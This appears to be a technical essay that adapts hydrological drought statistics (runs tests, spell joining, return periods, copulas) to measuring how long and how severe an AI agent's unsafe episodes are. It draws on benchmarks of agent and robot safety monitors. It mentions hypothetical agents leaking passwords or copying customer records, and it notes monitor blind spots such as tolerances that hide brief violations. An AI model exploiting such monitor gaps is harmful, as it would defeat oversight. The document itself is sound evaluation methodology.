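An evaluator can test for persistence by comparing the observed number of spells with the number expected if the same safe and unsafe steps came in random order. With U unsafe and S safe steps, the expected number of runs of both kinds is:

expected runs = 2US / (U + S) + 1

For 50 unsafe and 950 safe steps, this gives 96 runs, with a standard deviation of about 3. Agent A's record has 100 runs, half of them safe, and agent B's has only 3. According to RDocumentation's *TSA (version 1.3)*, a manual for statistical software, too few runs suggest that neighbouring values tend to stay together, and too many suggest that they oscillate. Agent B's unsafe steps clearly cluster. Agent A's count is within the range expected by chance, even though its lapses come every twentieth step. The test therefore does not detect regular spacing, but a histogram of the spacings would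 show it.

When unsafe steps are rare, the usual normal approximation for this test becomes unreliable. The evaluator can instead shuffle the steps within each trial thousands of times and count how often the longest spell is at least as long as the observed one. If one trial in ten goes badly throughout, shuffling steps across trials would make unsafe steps look persistent when they might only be concentrated in the bad trials.

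*Investigation of wet and dry years by runs* (Saldarriaga, 1969) bases a test on the mean run length. Unlike common tests based on correlations between successive values, it does not assume normally distributed data. This makes the test useful for safety signals, which are often zero for most of a trial and occasionally very large.

Noorain and colleagues used an even simpler measure, the chance of a correct step after a correct one minus the chance of a correct step after a wrong one. For a two-state chain, this difference equals r. It ranged from 0.32 to 1.00 across the models that made errors. But their first scoring rule had forced the chance of recovery to zero, so these values don't show how persistent the errors were.

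The result of any such test depends on whether the record contains acts or states. Yevjevich reported that the correlation between one year's rainfall and the next averaged 0.055 across 1,141 stations in western North America, compared with 0.197 for annual river flow at 446 stations in the region. The explanation was that river basins store water and carry it from wet years into dry ones. An agent's environment can similarly store the effects of its mistakes. Its unsafe acts might be nearly independent of one another, while the unsafe states they create, such as open folders and leaked passwords, persist.

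### How closely duration and severity are linked

An evaluator needs to report both duration and severity because long spells are not always the most severe. For a normal variable with independent steps and a threshold at its mean, Yevjevich gives a correlation of 0.80 between the two. Duration therefore accounts for 64% of the variation in severity (0.80 squared), and the remaining 36% comes from how far the signal passes the threshold.

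Duration and severity are less correlated when unsafe steps are rare. For spells above a level one standard deviation over the mean, which independent steps exceed 16% of the time, the correlation is 0.455, and duration accounts for 21% of the variation in severity. Extending the calculation to a level exceeded in 5% of steps gives a correlation of about 0.25, or 6% of the variation. Nearly every spell at that level lasts one step, so differences in severity come almost entirely from how far the spells rise above the level.

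Duration and total excess can be more strongly correlated when spells last longer. If agent B's average spell lasts 50 steps and the excess at each step is independent of the last, the correlation rises to 0.99, because the deep and shallow steps average out. But depth often persists too. For example, an open folder may contain one file or a thousand, and that number may stay the same while the folder is open. If each spell keeps its own depth, and depths vary as much as durations do, the correlation is only about 0.58. Evaluators should therefore report both duration and total excess unless their own data show that one is redundant.

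For a single spell, intensity adds no information, because it is just severity divided by duration. Over several spells, the average depends on how they are weighted. In the client-folder example, the mean of the three intensities is 3.3 accounts, which gives each spell equal weight. Dividing total severity by total duration gives each unsafe step equal weight, and the result is 2.1.

### When the chance of leaving changes

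In a two-state chain, the chance of leaving the unsafe state is the same after 100 unsafe steps as after one. This is often implausible for an agent. An agent that checks its work immediately may correct most mistakes within a step or two, but a mistake it misses may remain until a person finds it. The chance of leaving then falls as the spell goes on. With an audit every 50 steps, the chance would instead rise as the audit approaches.

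Suppose 90% of an agent's unsafe spells have a mean duration of 2 steps and the other 10% have a mean of 82, with geometric durations in each group. The overall mean is 10 steps. A chain fitted to that mean, with b = 0.1, predicts that about one spell in 34,000 will last 100 steps or more, but the true figure is one in 34. The chain would give the correct exposure and mean duration but underestimate the frequency of these long spells by a factor of about 1,000.

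The simple chain has a similar problem with weather records. Wilks and Wilby report that it produces too few long dry spells for some climates. One remedy is to let the next day depend on the last two or three days, but each extra day doubles the number of probabilities to estimate. Another is to extend the memory only for dry spells, which the chain models poorly. Researchers can also drop the daily probabilities and fit distributions to the lengths of wet and dry spells, such as the mixture of two geometric distributions in the example above.

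These richer models need more data. Wilks and Wilby warn that models of spell length can give poor estimates with less than 25 years of observations. It can even be unclear how many previous days a chain should depend on. For the Tel Aviv rainfall data, one standard criterion gave two days, while another, which Wilks and Wilby prefer for long weather records, gave one.

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, tested the assumption that a language-model agent's next safety level depends only on its current one. They recorded 357 trials of an agent based on Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, and graded each step on five levels from "safe" to "violated". A statistical test rejected the assumption. A model that used only the current level predicted the next one correctly 75.3% of the time, compared with 83.6% for a model that used the last three. However, their alarm system caught 94.7%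 of violating test trials whether it used one level or two.

That is reassuring for an alarm that looks a few steps ahead, but less so for estimates of long spells. Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated that an agent at the "critical" level, one below "violated", had a 93% chance of staying there at the next step. If that chance never changed, the average stay would be about 14 steps. Their trials averaged 8.3 steps and none exceeded 25, so the 14-step figure depends heavily on behaviour beyond the end of a typical trial.

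The chain also assumes that the probabilities a and b stay the same throughout a trial. Sharma and Panu note that the theory of runs requires a series whose basic statistical properties do not change over time. Hydrologists usually adjust monthly river flows for the season before applying the theory, and weather modellers fit separate probabilities for each calendar month. If an agent makes more mistakes late in a trial, an evaluator could estimate a and b separately for early and late steps.

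### Spells that end in failure or never end

Some violations cannot end. Dhodapkar and Pishori treat "violated" as permanent because nobody can "unleak" data. In the notation above, b is zero and the mean duration is infinite, so their model predicts how soon a violation will happen, not how long it will last. The model also implies that every agent will eventually commit a violation if left running, but they acknowledge that this follows from its design. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) likewise uses a chain with permanent end states, success and fatal failure, to estimate the chance that an agent will end in success.

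Duration is worth measuring only for states that can end. For example, the state "the leaked password still works" can end when someone revokes the password, so its duration matters. "A stranger has read the password" is permanent, so the useful measurements are when it happened and how many strangers read it.

An unsafe spell may end in failure rather than recovery. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a model with three states, in which an agent that has made an error can either recover or go on to fail. If r is the chance of recovery at each step and f the chance of failure, the average time spent in the error state is 1/(r + f). An agent with a 20% chance of recovery and a 5% chance of failure stays there for four steps on average. An agent with a 5% chance of recovery and a 20% chance of failure stays there just as long, but 80% of its errors end in failure, compared with 20%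 for the first agent. Evaluators should record how each spell ended as well as how long it lasted, so that they don't mistake a quick failure for a quick recovery.

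## Deciding when one unsafe episode ends and the next begins

A list of unsafe spells can split one failure into several. Suppose an agent is copying customer records to a private account. It uploads three files, lists a folder to see what remains, and uploads three more. If the evaluator judges each step separately, the harmless listing turns one seven-step violation into two three-step spells. An episode is one or more spells that an evaluator treats as a single event under a stated rule. The rule must define how much recovery ends an episode and whether very short spells count.

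### Two problems that came with daily data

Hydrologists first applied the theory of runs to monthly and annual data. *Hydrological drought characteristics*, by Hisdal, Tallaksen and colleagues, describes two problems that appeared when hydrologists moved to daily river flows. During a long dry period, rainstorms can lift a river above the threshold for a day or two and split a single drought into several. These droughts are "mutually dependent", so counting each one exaggerates how often droughts begin. Daily data also contain many minor droughts that last about a day and have tiny deficits. In 49 years of flows on the Ngaruroro, a river in New Zealand, the chapter's method found 210 droughts and discarded 99 of them as minor.

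Agent logs are likely to have both problems. Judging states instead of acts prevents some false splits, since the customer records are still in the private account while the agent lists the folder. It doesn't help when the state itself keeps switching between safe and unsafe, as when a robot's grip force hovers around its limit. For an agent, the equivalent of a minor drought might be a contact that exceeds the force limit for one controller tick, or a safe step that the judge wrongly flagged.

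### Three ways to join spells

In 1997, Tallaksen and colleagues compared three joining procedures on two Danish rivers. We can illustrate each procedure with the client folder from the previous section, which has a limit of two outside accounts. Its three unsafe spells, at steps 3–5, 9 and 12–15, have severities of 6, 7 and 4 account-steps.

The **moving-average** procedure replaces each value with the average of the values around it, then identifies spells in the smoothed series. Tallaksen and colleagues recommended a 10-day window for rivers. With a three-step window, the folder's last two spells merge into one episode at steps 8–15. But smoothing cuts the peak at step 9 from 9 accounts to 4.3 and makes step 8 look unsafe when it was not.

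**Sequent peak algorithm.** Engineers use this algorithm to work out how large a reservoir must be. It keeps a running total of the water shortage, which rises when the river is below the threshold and falls when the river is above it. For an agent whose signal v(t) should stay at or below a limit ε, the running total is:

w(t) = max(0, w(t−1) + v(t) − ε)

*A global evaluation of streamflow drought characteristics* (Fleig, Tallaksen and colleagues, 2006) describes a version in which an episode starts when w rises above zero and ends when w reaches its peak. The peak value is the episode's severity. In the folder example, w reaches 6 at step 5, falls only to 5 before the next spell, and peaks at 16 at step 15, so steps 3–15 form a single episode.

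The algorithm assumes that safe time makes up for unsafe time. This holds for water in a reservoir and for an agent with a limit on its average spending over a week, but not for the folder, because restricting access later does not undo what outsiders have already read.

**Inter-event time and volume criterion.** This procedure leaves the data unchanged and joins two neighbouring spells if they pass two tests:

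g ≤ g_max and z / S₁ < p

Here g is the number of safe steps between the spells, z is the total amount by which the signal stayed on the safe side of the limit during that gap, and S₁ is the severity of the earlier spell. The joined episode has:

duration = d₁ + d₂ + g

severity = S₁ + S₂ − z

The procedure then compares the joined episode with the next spell in the same way. lfstat's *Pooling Procedures of Low Flow Events*, a manual page for hydrology software, gives default limits of five days for the gap and 0.1 for the ratio. With steps in place of days, these limits keep the folder's first spell separate. The gap after it is only three steps, but z is 1 and S₁ is 6, so the ratio is 0.17, which is above the limit. The next gap has a ratio of zero, and the last two spells join.

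| Procedure | Episodes | Severity (account-steps) |
|---|---|---|
| No joining | Steps 3–5, 9 and 12–15 | 6, 7 and 4 |
| Moving average over 3 steps | Steps 2–5 and 8–15 | 5.3 and 10.3 |
| Sequent peak algorithm | Steps 3–15 | 16 |
| Gap of up to 5 steps, ratio under 0.1 | Steps 3–5 and 9–15 | 6 and 11 |
| Gap of up to 5 steps, no ratio test | Steps 3–15 | 17 |

The last row adds the severities without subtracting z, following Fleig and colleagues, who suggest subtracting it in studies of reservoir management, where a surplus refills the reservoir. For most safety violations, addition alone makes more sense. Fleig and colleagues also distinguish the "full" duration of a joined episode, which includes the gaps, from its "real" duration, which does not. The episode in the last row has a full duration of 13 steps and a real duration of 8. An evaluator who joins spells should report both durations.

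### Choosing a procedure

Hisdal and Tallaksen report that the inter-event criterion performed worse than the other two procedures in the 1997 comparison, but later work made the choice less clear. Fleig and colleagues tested the procedures on 15 rivers around the world, using a gap rule without the ratio test, and found a serious flaw in the sequent peak algorithm. The 1977 drought on the Lindenborg, a Danish river, was the fourth most severe in a 35-year record. When they raised the threshold slightly, the algorithm joined the droughts of 1975, 1976 and 1977 and ended the combined event at its peak in October 1976, so it treated 1977 as free of drought.

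The same could happen with the folder. If one account too many had access at step 19, w would rise to 15, still below its earlier peak of 16, so the new violation would not appear in the results.

The gap rule has the opposite weakness. On a Hawaiian stream whose flow changes quickly, a five-day rule joined seven minor droughts to a later major one, which moved the start of the event from 19 September 1945 back to 13 August. Fleig and colleagues considered the moving average the most flexible procedure for comparing rivers, but they used the gap rule for most of their drought frequency estimates. In some rivers, the moving average had made neighbouring droughts dependent on each other.

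For AI agents, the gap rule seems the best default. It works on yes/no records, does not alter the data and is easy to state. However, a small change in the maximum gap can greatly change the results. Agent A, which opens its server at every twentieth step, has 19 safe steps between lapses. A maximum gap of 18 steps leaves 50 one-step episodes, while a maximum of 19 merges them into one episode with a full duration of 981 steps, only 50 of them unsafe.

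An evaluator can look for such jumps by trying several gaps. Fleig and colleagues calculated average drought duration and deficit for gaps of 0 to 30 days and found that, for most rivers, both began to level out at about five days. If the average duration of an agent's unsafe episodes also levels out, the exact gap matters little beyond that point. If it keeps rising or suddenly jumps, a duration calculated by joining episodes with a single gap will be misleading.

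The wording of the rule matters too. In their Ngaruroro example, Hisdal and colleagues say they join droughts that are at most two days apart. But their yearly summary lists droughts of 21 and 23 days in early 1968 as two events, even though only 9 and 10 March separated them. lfstat joins droughts only if the gap is *less than* the stated number of days, which would produce this result. A short worked example beside the rule would prevent this confusion.

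### Dropping minor episodes

Joining spells does not remove isolated trivial ones, so hydrologists often delete the smallest events. In 2000, Kjeldsen and colleagues suggested removing the smallest 40% of droughts because these small droughts complicate statistical modelling of the most extreme ones. Hisdal and Tallaksen pass on this advice but call the 40% figure arbitrary. Fleig and colleagues tried nine combinations of limits and chose to drop droughts that lasted under three days or had a deficit below 0.5% of the largest on record. They add that another combination might suit an individual river better.

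Relative limits like these work poorly for comparing agents. Removing the smallest 40% would delete two of a careful agent's five episodes, even if all five were serious. If the limit is a percentage of the largest episode, an agent's count could fall because its worst episode got worse. A fixed minimum, such as three steps, at least applies equally to every agent.

A minimum duration can also remove severe events. In the Ngaruroro example, Hisdal and colleagues dropped any drought that lasted under five days or had a very small deficit. They therefore discarded a four-day drought with a deficit of about 294,000 cubic metres but kept a six-day drought with a deficit of 104,000. The folder's most severe spell lasted only one step, so a minimum duration would remove it too. It is safer to drop an episode only if it is both short and mild.

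### What judge errors do to a long episode

Agent B left its server open for 50 consecutive steps in a 1,000-step trial. Suppose a judge misses 5% of unsafe steps and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, and that its errors are independent. On average, it flags 47.5 of the 50 unsafe steps and 9.5 of the 950 safe ones, or 57 in total. An evaluator who reported only exposure would report 5.7% instead of 5%.

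The durations are much further off. The judge misses an average of 2.5 steps inside the block, which breaks it into about three pieces. The false flags add about nine more episodes, nearly all one step long. The single 50-step episode is therefore recorded as about 13 episodes with a mean length of 4.5 steps, and the longest is about 29 steps on average. In the two-state model from the previous section, the estimated chance of leaving the unsafe state would be 0.22 per step, eleven times the true value of 0.02.

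A simple fix is to join spells separated by no more than two safe steps, then drop any episode with fewer than three flagged steps. Joining almost always fills the gaps in the block, because the judge misses three steps in a row there in fewer than 1% of trials. Dropping the short episodes removes nearly all the false flags. In about 98% of trials, the result is a single episode of about 50 steps.

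Two details affect how well this works:

- **What the minimum counts.** If two false flags have one safe step between them, joining produces an episode with a full duration of three steps, which passes a three-step minimum. About one trial in six would contain a false episode of this kind. Counting only flagged steps reduces this to about one in a hundred.
- **The order of the two operations.** If the evaluator drops short spells first, a one- or two-step piece between two misses disappears and leaves a hole too wide to close. This would split agent B's episode in about one trial in six. The Ngaruroro example uses this order.

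Bridging short gaps between unsafe steps works only if the judge's errors are scattered. A judge that misunderstands one tool may miss every step that uses it. If it misses ten unsafe steps in a row in the middle of an episode, a rule that bridges gaps of up to two steps will still count that episode as two.

The rule also discards real lapses. Agent A's 50 openings each last one step, so the rule deletes all of them and agent A appears perfectly safe. A robot whose isolated violent contacts each last only one or two control steps would appear safe too.

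An evaluator can limit this damage by counting the short episodes before dropping them. With this judge, a perfectly safe agent would receive about 10 false flags in 1,000 steps, while agent A would receive about 57 flags. That excess is strong evidence that most of agent A's flags mark real lapses, even though the evaluator can't tell which ones do. A person could then review the short episodes, starting with the most severe.

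### When an agent counts as safe again

A recovery condition is what must be true before an episode ends. Hisdal and colleagues note that a burst of high flow may interrupt a drought without ending it, so analysts must decide how far the river has to rise above the threshold or how long it has to stay there. They accept that this choice is partly subjective and recommend testing how much it affects the results.

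The simplest condition for ending an agent's unsafe episode is a set number of consecutive safe steps. Requiring three has the same effect as joining unsafe spells separated by one or two safe steps. In the folder example, the agent recovers after step 5 but not after step 9, because only two safe steps follow step 9 before the next violation. A monitor that runs during the trial cannot confirm the first recovery until step 8. It should then date the end of the episode back to step 5, or it will record every episode three steps too long.

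Other recovery conditions depend on the harm. If an agent publishes a password, the unsafe episode ends when someone revokes the password. An agent that pauses a harmful plan to run some tests has not abandoned the plan, so an evaluator might require it to reverse the harmful steps or tell the user about them before counting the episode as over.

Ordinary monitors have no recovery condition. *SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robot arms, gives the example of a rule that a robot must hold an object steadily from grasp to release. Software turns the rule into a monitor with three states: waiting for a grasp, holding the object and violated. Once the monitor enters the "violated" state, it stays there. It correctly reports that the robot broke the rule, but it cannot record whether the grip became steady again, how long it was unsteady or whether it slipped a second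 time.

Huang and colleagues therefore pair each rule with a recovery condition. For the grasp, recovery means the object is moving with the gripper again or the robot is no longer holding it. When this happens, the monitor records the end of the violation and resets to detect the next one. One trial can then produce a list of violations with a duration for each, instead of a single pass or fail.

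They also had to filter out flickering signals. In their data on whether objects were stable, noise lasted one or two 50-millisecond frames, while genuine stable periods lasted at least seven. They set the filter between the two, at five frames. A gap like this is a better basis for a minimum duration than an arbitrary percentage, and evaluators of other agents could look for one in their own logs.

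The durations of unwanted contacts had no such gap. Huang and colleagues chose to tolerate the first 20 frames of contact, or one second, and flag it only from the 21st. When they varied this limit, the monitor agreed with all 100 human-checked cases at limits up to 20 frames, but with only 75% at 40. The tolerance also shortens recorded violations. A 30-frame contact appears as a 10-frame violation, and a hard blow lasting half a second does not appear at all.

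Some of the benchmark's recovery conditions do not require the robot to be safe. If a robot begins an action in unsafe conditions, the monitor can reset when the attempt ends, even if the conditions are still unsafe. A robot that pushes a drawer into an obstacle has 100 frames to start backing away. Without this deadline, a rule that the robot must "eventually" retreat could fail only at the last frame, leaving no time to observe a recovery. But the recovery condition accepts either a retreat or the expiry of the deadline, so the monitor can reset while the robot is still pushing. These resets work for counting repeated violations, but they can understate how long the danger lasted.

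Other conditions for ending an episode may be impossible to meet. The benchmark's kitchen simulator has no cleaning action, so once a robot arm has touched raw meat for more than a second, it stays contaminated until the trial ends. The length of the episode therefore depends on when the contact happened and how long the trial ran, and doesn't measure how quickly the robot would have cleaned itself.

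## Estimating how often long or severe episodes occur

To decide how closely to supervise an agent, a developer needs to know how often an episode of a given length or severity is likely to happen, as well as what the agent did during testing. Hydrologists express this frequency as a return period, the average time between events of at least a given size. Applying return periods to agents is a proposed extension of their method, and the agent figures below are calculated, not measured.

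### From a list of episodes to a return period

Suppose a long record contains M episodes that start L steps apart on average, so it covers about M × L steps. If each episode has a chance p of reaching the stated size, about M × p of them do. Dividing the first number by the second gives the average distance between large episodes:

return period = L / p

Shiau and Shen (2001), in *Recurrence Analysis of Hydrologic Droughts of Differing Severity*, derived this result for droughts of a given severity or greater. Cancelliere (2008), in *Stochastic Characterization of Droughts in Stationary and Periodic Series*, explains their reasoning. On average, it takes 1/p droughts to get from one large drought to the next, and each takes L years.

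Agent B's episodes start 1,000 steps apart on average, and at each unsafe step it has a 2% chance of recovering. An episode reaches 100 steps only if the agent misses 99 chances to recover:

p = 0.98^99 = 0.135

return period = 1,000 / 0.135 ≈ 7,400 steps

The same calculation gives a return period of 2,700 steps for episodes lasting at least 50 steps, and 56,000 steps for episodes lasting at least 200. Every extra 100 steps of duration multiplies the return period by about 7.5.

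A return period is an average, so the actual gaps between episodes vary. In any 7,400 steps, agent B has about a 63% chance of at least one 100-step episode. Cancelliere also notes that some hydrologists use the term for the average wait from an arbitrary moment until the first large event. For agent B, the two definitions give values that differ by only about 2%.

Two details of the formula are easy to get wrong: the unit, and the difference between "at least" and "more than". Halwatura, Lechner and Arnold (2015), in *Drought severity–duration–frequency curves*, print a version with 1 in place of L, which gives the interval as a number of droughts instead of years. For agent B it would give 7.4 episodes. The difference between "at least" and "more than" matters when durations are whole numbers. For the earlier agent whose steps each had an independent 5% chance of being unsafe, confusing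 the two changes the return period by a factor of 20.

The formula can be checked against a long river record. *Stochastic renewal model of low-flow streamflow sequences* (Loaiciga and Leipnik, 1996) studied 430 years of flow in California's Santa Ynez River, which other researchers had reconstructed from tree rings. It counted a year as dry if its flow was below the median. If years are independent, a dry spell should start every 4 years on average. The record has 105 dry spells, or one every 4.1 years.

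| Length of dry spell | Number observed | Observed return period | Return period from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 32 | 13 years | 16 years |
| 5 years or more | 6 | 72 years | 64 years |
| 6 years or more | 2 | 215 years | 128 years |

The formula is reasonably accurate for droughts of up to five years. It is hard to test beyond that, because only two dry spells in more than four centuries lasted six years. Loaiciga and Leipnik give a return period of about 108 years for five-year droughts, but they count only the four that lasted exactly five years. A water manager would usually want the 72-year figure, which includes the longer droughts.

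### Long and severe, or long or severe

An episode can be unusually long, unusually severe or both. Agent C, an invented example, rents cloud servers and may spend up to $10 per step. A step is unsafe if the agent spends more than that, and an episode's severity is its total overspend in dollars. Agent C's episodes have the same durations and spacing as agent B's. The overspend per episode averages $200 and follows an exponential distribution, in which larger values are steadily rarer. One episode in ten lasts at least 115 steps, and one in ten overspends by at least $460, so each of these events has a return period of 10,000 steps.

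Shiau later extended the method to two dimensions. Mirabbasi, Fakheri-Fard and Dinpashoh (2011), in *Bivariate drought frequency analysis using the copula method*, give the two formulas, where D is duration and S is severity:

return period of "long and severe" = L / P(D ≥ d and S ≥ s)

return period of "long or severe" = L / P(D ≥ d or S ≥ s)

The "and" version suits harms that need both conditions, such as a theft that requires a wide opening and enough time to use it. The "or" version suits cases where either condition alone is unacceptable. Long episodes and severe episodes are each at least as common as "and" events and at most as common as "or" events.

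Both formulas require the probability that an episode is both long and severe. Hydrologists usually estimate it with a copula, a function that joins two distributions into one. The analyst replaces each duration with the share of episodes that are shorter and each severity with the share that are milder, and the copula describes how these two rankings are related. This lets the analyst use a geometric distribution for durations and a different kind for severities.

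If u is the share of episodes shorter than d, v is the share milder than s, and C(u, v) is the share that are both, then:

P(D ≥ d and S ≥ s) = 1 − u − v + C(u, v)

The last term is there because subtracting u and v removes the short, mild episodes twice. The Gumbel copula, a common choice for droughts, has this form:

C(u, v) = exp(−[(−ln u)^θ + (−ln v)^θ]^(1/θ))

The parameter θ sets the strength of the link between length and severity, and θ = 1 means no link. For the longest tenth and the most severe tenth of agent C's episodes, u and v are both 0.9. With θ = 2, C(u, v) is 0.862, so 6.2% of episodes are both long and severe. The table compares this result with those from other assumptions, including a Clayton copula with the same overall rank correlation as the Gumbel.

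| Link between duration and severity | Share of episodes both long and severe | Return period, long and severe | Return period, long or severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 100,000 steps | 5,300 steps |
| Clayton copula | 2.5% | 40,000 steps | 5,700 steps |
| Gumbel copula | 6.2% | 16,000 steps | 7,200 steps |
| Identical rankings | 10% | 10,000 steps | 10,000 steps |

The Clayton copula links the shortest episodes closely to the mildest but the longest only loosely to the most severe, while the Gumbel links the longest closely to the most severe. *Tail dependence of Bivariate Copulas for Drought Severity and Duration*, by Lee, Modarres and Ouarda, reports a similar gap in real data from Anzali in Iran. For droughts of at least five months with a severity of at least 5, the estimated return period was about 14 years if duration and severity were independent, 7 years with a Clayton copula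 and 4 years with each of three other copulas. The paper concludes that the Clayton copula made serious droughts look rarer than they were. The same error would make an agent's worst episodes look rarer than they are.

Choosing a copula therefore requires evidence about the largest episodes, which are also the rarest. Durations measured in whole numbers, such as an agent's steps, make the choice harder because many episodes tie. *Space-time Trends in U.S. Meteorological Droughts* (2015) warns about such ties, and *Identifiability and inference for copula-based semiparametric models for random vectors* (2023) develops a method that treats drought duration as a whole number. If most episodes last only one or two steps, a simple count of the long, severe ones may be more reliable than any copula.

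### Building a duration-severity-frequency curve

A duration-severity-frequency curve shows all the combinations of duration and severity that share one return period. *Joint return levels of maximum temperature and minimum relative humidity* (2026) makes the general point that with two variables, a return period corresponds to a curve and not a single value. Halwatura and colleagues build their curves in four steps, which would work like this for agent C:

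1. List the episodes with their durations and severities. Suppose the record covers 200,000 steps and contains 200 episodes, so the mean spacing is 1,000 steps.
2. Fit a distribution to each quantity. Here these are a geometric distribution with a mean of 50 steps and an exponential distribution with a mean of $200.
3. Choose a copula and fit it to the pairs. Here it is the Gumbel copula with θ = 2.
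4. Choose a return period and find the combinations that match it. For 10,000 steps, the chance that an episode passes both levels must be 1,000/10,000, or 10%.

The table gives points on two of agent C's "long and severe" curves.

| Episode lasts at least | Overspend with a 10,000-step return period | Overspend with a 100,000-step return period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | $460 | $920 |
| 50 steps | $440 | $920 |
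| 100 steps | $330 | $910 |
| 200 steps | none | $830 |

Each column is one curve. The $330 entry means that an episode of at least 100 steps with an overspend of at least $330 happens about once in 10,000 steps. The 200-step row has no entry in that column because episodes that long happen only once in 56,000 steps, whatever the overspend. The curves are almost flat at first because, under the Gumbel copula, very large overspends nearly always come with long episodes, so requiring 50 steps excludes few of them.

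The developer can check the curves against the original list. For any point in the first column, about 20 of the 200 episodes should be at least that long and that costly, and for any point in the second column, about two.

Other studies draw different curves under similar names. *Space-time Trends in U.S. Meteorological Droughts* uses conditional return periods, which describe how severe a drought is likely to be given its duration. Halwatura and colleagues mainly plot "long or severe" curves. In their results for short-term droughts, a drought with a severity of 14 or a duration of 17 months recurs every 50 years in Mount Isa, an arid Australian town, every 100 years in Sydney, and every 100,000 years in tropical Weipa.

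The Weipa estimate uses 34 years of data, so a figure of 100,000 years reflects the shape of the fitted distributions far more than anything observed there, even though Halwatura and colleagues call their results descriptive rather than predictive. Yevjevich wrote that observed events alone can give return periods no longer than the record. By that standard, agent C's 200,000-step record is long enough for both columns of the table, although the second column is based on about two episodes.

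### The worst episode in each trial, or every large one

An evaluator can estimate return periods from the worst episode in each block of time or from every episode above a minimum size. Hydrologists often use the worst event of each year. For an agent, the natural block is a trial.

The two methods nearly agree on rare events. If a trial contains λ large episodes on average and they occur independently, the share of trials with at least one is:

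1 − e^(−λ)

With an average of one large episode per ten trials, 9.5% of trials contain at least one, so the return period is 10.5 trials by the first method and 10 trials by the second. With an average of one large episode per trial, the return periods are 1.6 trials and 1 trial.

Taking the worst episode from each trial works well when there are many short trials. Each trial starts afresh, so the results are close to independent, whereas episodes within a trial may share a cause, such as a confusing instruction. The estimate is also easy to use, because it gives the share of tasks in which an episode reaches a given length or severity.

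When there are only a few long trials, keeping just the worst episode from each wastes most of the data. Ten trials of 100,000 steps each would contain about 1,000 episodes for agent B, including about 135 that last at least 100 steps, but this method would keep only ten. Listing every large episode is better here, provided the evaluator has joined spells that belong to the same failure.

Worst episodes are comparable only between trials of equal length. Agent B's longest episode has a median of about 133 steps in a 10,000-step trial and 247 steps in a 100,000-step trial, even though the agent behaves the same way in both. Guerrero-Salazar and Yevjevich therefore calculate the distribution of the longest run separately for each sample size.

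### What a few episodes can support

If durations are geometric and the average is much longer than one step, the standard error of the mean from n episodes is approximately:

standard error = mean / √n

For ten episodes, this error is about 32% of the mean, and for 100 it is 10%. The error grows when the evaluator uses the mean to estimate the chance of a very long episode. The table shows approximate 95% confidence ranges for return periods when the observed mean duration is 50 steps. The ranges assume that the mean spacing is known to be 1,000 steps, so the real uncertainty is larger.

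| Episodes observed | Return period of 100 steps or more | Return period of 200 steps or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,600 to 31,000 steps | 7,000 to 1,000,000 steps |
| 100 | 5,100 to 11,000 steps | 26,000 to 130,000 steps |
| 1,000 | 6,500 to 8,400 steps | 44,000 to 72,000 steps |

Even if everyone agrees on the threshold, the joining rule and the distribution, ten episodes leave a wide range of estimates for how often agent B has a 200-step episode. That range is proportionally wider than the 75 to 3,000 years estimated for the 1930s Missouri drought. An evaluator who publishes "once in 56,000 steps" should therefore include the range and the number of episodes beside it.

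The choice of distribution can matter even more than the number of episodes. The agent described earlier usually recovers quickly but occasionally takes very long. Assuming that it has a constant chance of recovery would make the estimated return period of a 100-step episode about 1,000 times too long.

A similar problem arises when a safety signal depends on its own past values. Cancelliere studied a simulated river whose flow each year depends partly on the previous year's flow, and marked each year as dry or not dry. If the correlation between successive years is 0.9, his formulas give an 80% chance that a year is dry when the year two years earlier was dry. A two-state chain predicts 75%. The chain therefore underestimates how often long droughts occur, and it could also underestimate how often long unsafe episodes occur for an agent whose excess spending or contact force rises and falls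 slowly.

When records are short, hydrologists can fit a model to the whole series and use it to simulate a much longer one. *Nonparametric Approach for Bivariate Drought Characterization Using Palmer Drought Index* (2006) uses synthetic data in this way. Cancelliere argues that deriving drought probabilities from the whole series is more reliable than fitting a distribution to a few droughts. This approach should also help with agents, since even a trial with one episode contains many informative steps. But the simulation won't include any kind of failure that the model leaves out.

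Sometimes an evaluator sees no large episodes at all. If the true return period is T, the chance of seeing none in N steps is about e^(−N/T), which falls to 5% when N is three times T. So after N steps without such an episode, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that:

return period ≥ N / 3

A record of 30,000 steps without a long or severe episode supports a return period of at least 10,000 steps. The same rule applies to trials. Qi and colleagues suggested keeping catastrophic outcomes below 0.1% of trials, and demonstrating this would take about 3,000 trials without a catastrophic outcome. Such a record isn't evidence that an event is rare if the trials were too short for it to occur. For example, a 200-step trial can't contain a 250-step episode.

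### Episodes that the end of a trial cuts short

If a trial stops while the agent is still unsafe, the evaluator knows only the episode's minimum length. Statisticians call such a duration censored. Deleting censored episodes removes the longest ones most often, because a long episode is more likely to still be in progress when the trial ends.

Suppose an evaluator tests agent B in 100-step trials, and its episodes are equally likely to start at any step. About 43% of the episodes would still be in progress when their trial ends. The table compares three ways of handling these unfinished episodes, with the mean spacing fixed at 1,000 steps.

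| Treatment of censored episodes | Estimated mean duration | Estimated return period of 100 steps or more |
|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 24 steps | 65,000 steps |
| Treat them as if they ended with the trial | 29 steps | 33,000 steps |
| Divide unsafe steps by observed recoveries | 50 steps | 7,400 steps |

Deleting the censored episodes makes a 100-step episode look about nine times rarer than it is. The third method gives the right answer because it counts every unsafe step as a chance to recover, whether or not the episode finished. It leaves out the last step of each trial, since no later step shows whether the agent recovered. In 1,000-step trials this error is much smaller, because only about 5% of agent B's episodes would be censored.

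The third method assumes a constant chance of recovery. Without that assumption, an evaluator can estimate the chance separately at each step, for example by calculating the share of episodes that reached step 20 and ended at the next step. Multiplying the chances of *not* recovering at each step up to a given length estimates the share of episodes that last that long. This is the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study early. It still gives no information about durations beyond the longest one observed.

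Both methods also assume that trials stop for reasons unrelated to the episode. If a supervisor stops a trial because the agent is doing something alarming, the censored episodes are probably worse than the others, and both methods will underestimate how long such episodes last when nobody intervenes.

### When the agent or its tasks change

Loaiciga and Leipnik's model assumes that a drought's duration does not affect the wait until the next one. This assumption may often be false for agents. For example, a supervisor may watch an agent closely for a while after a long violation. The return period would still be correct as a long-run average, but it would overstate the risk just after a long episode and understate it later.

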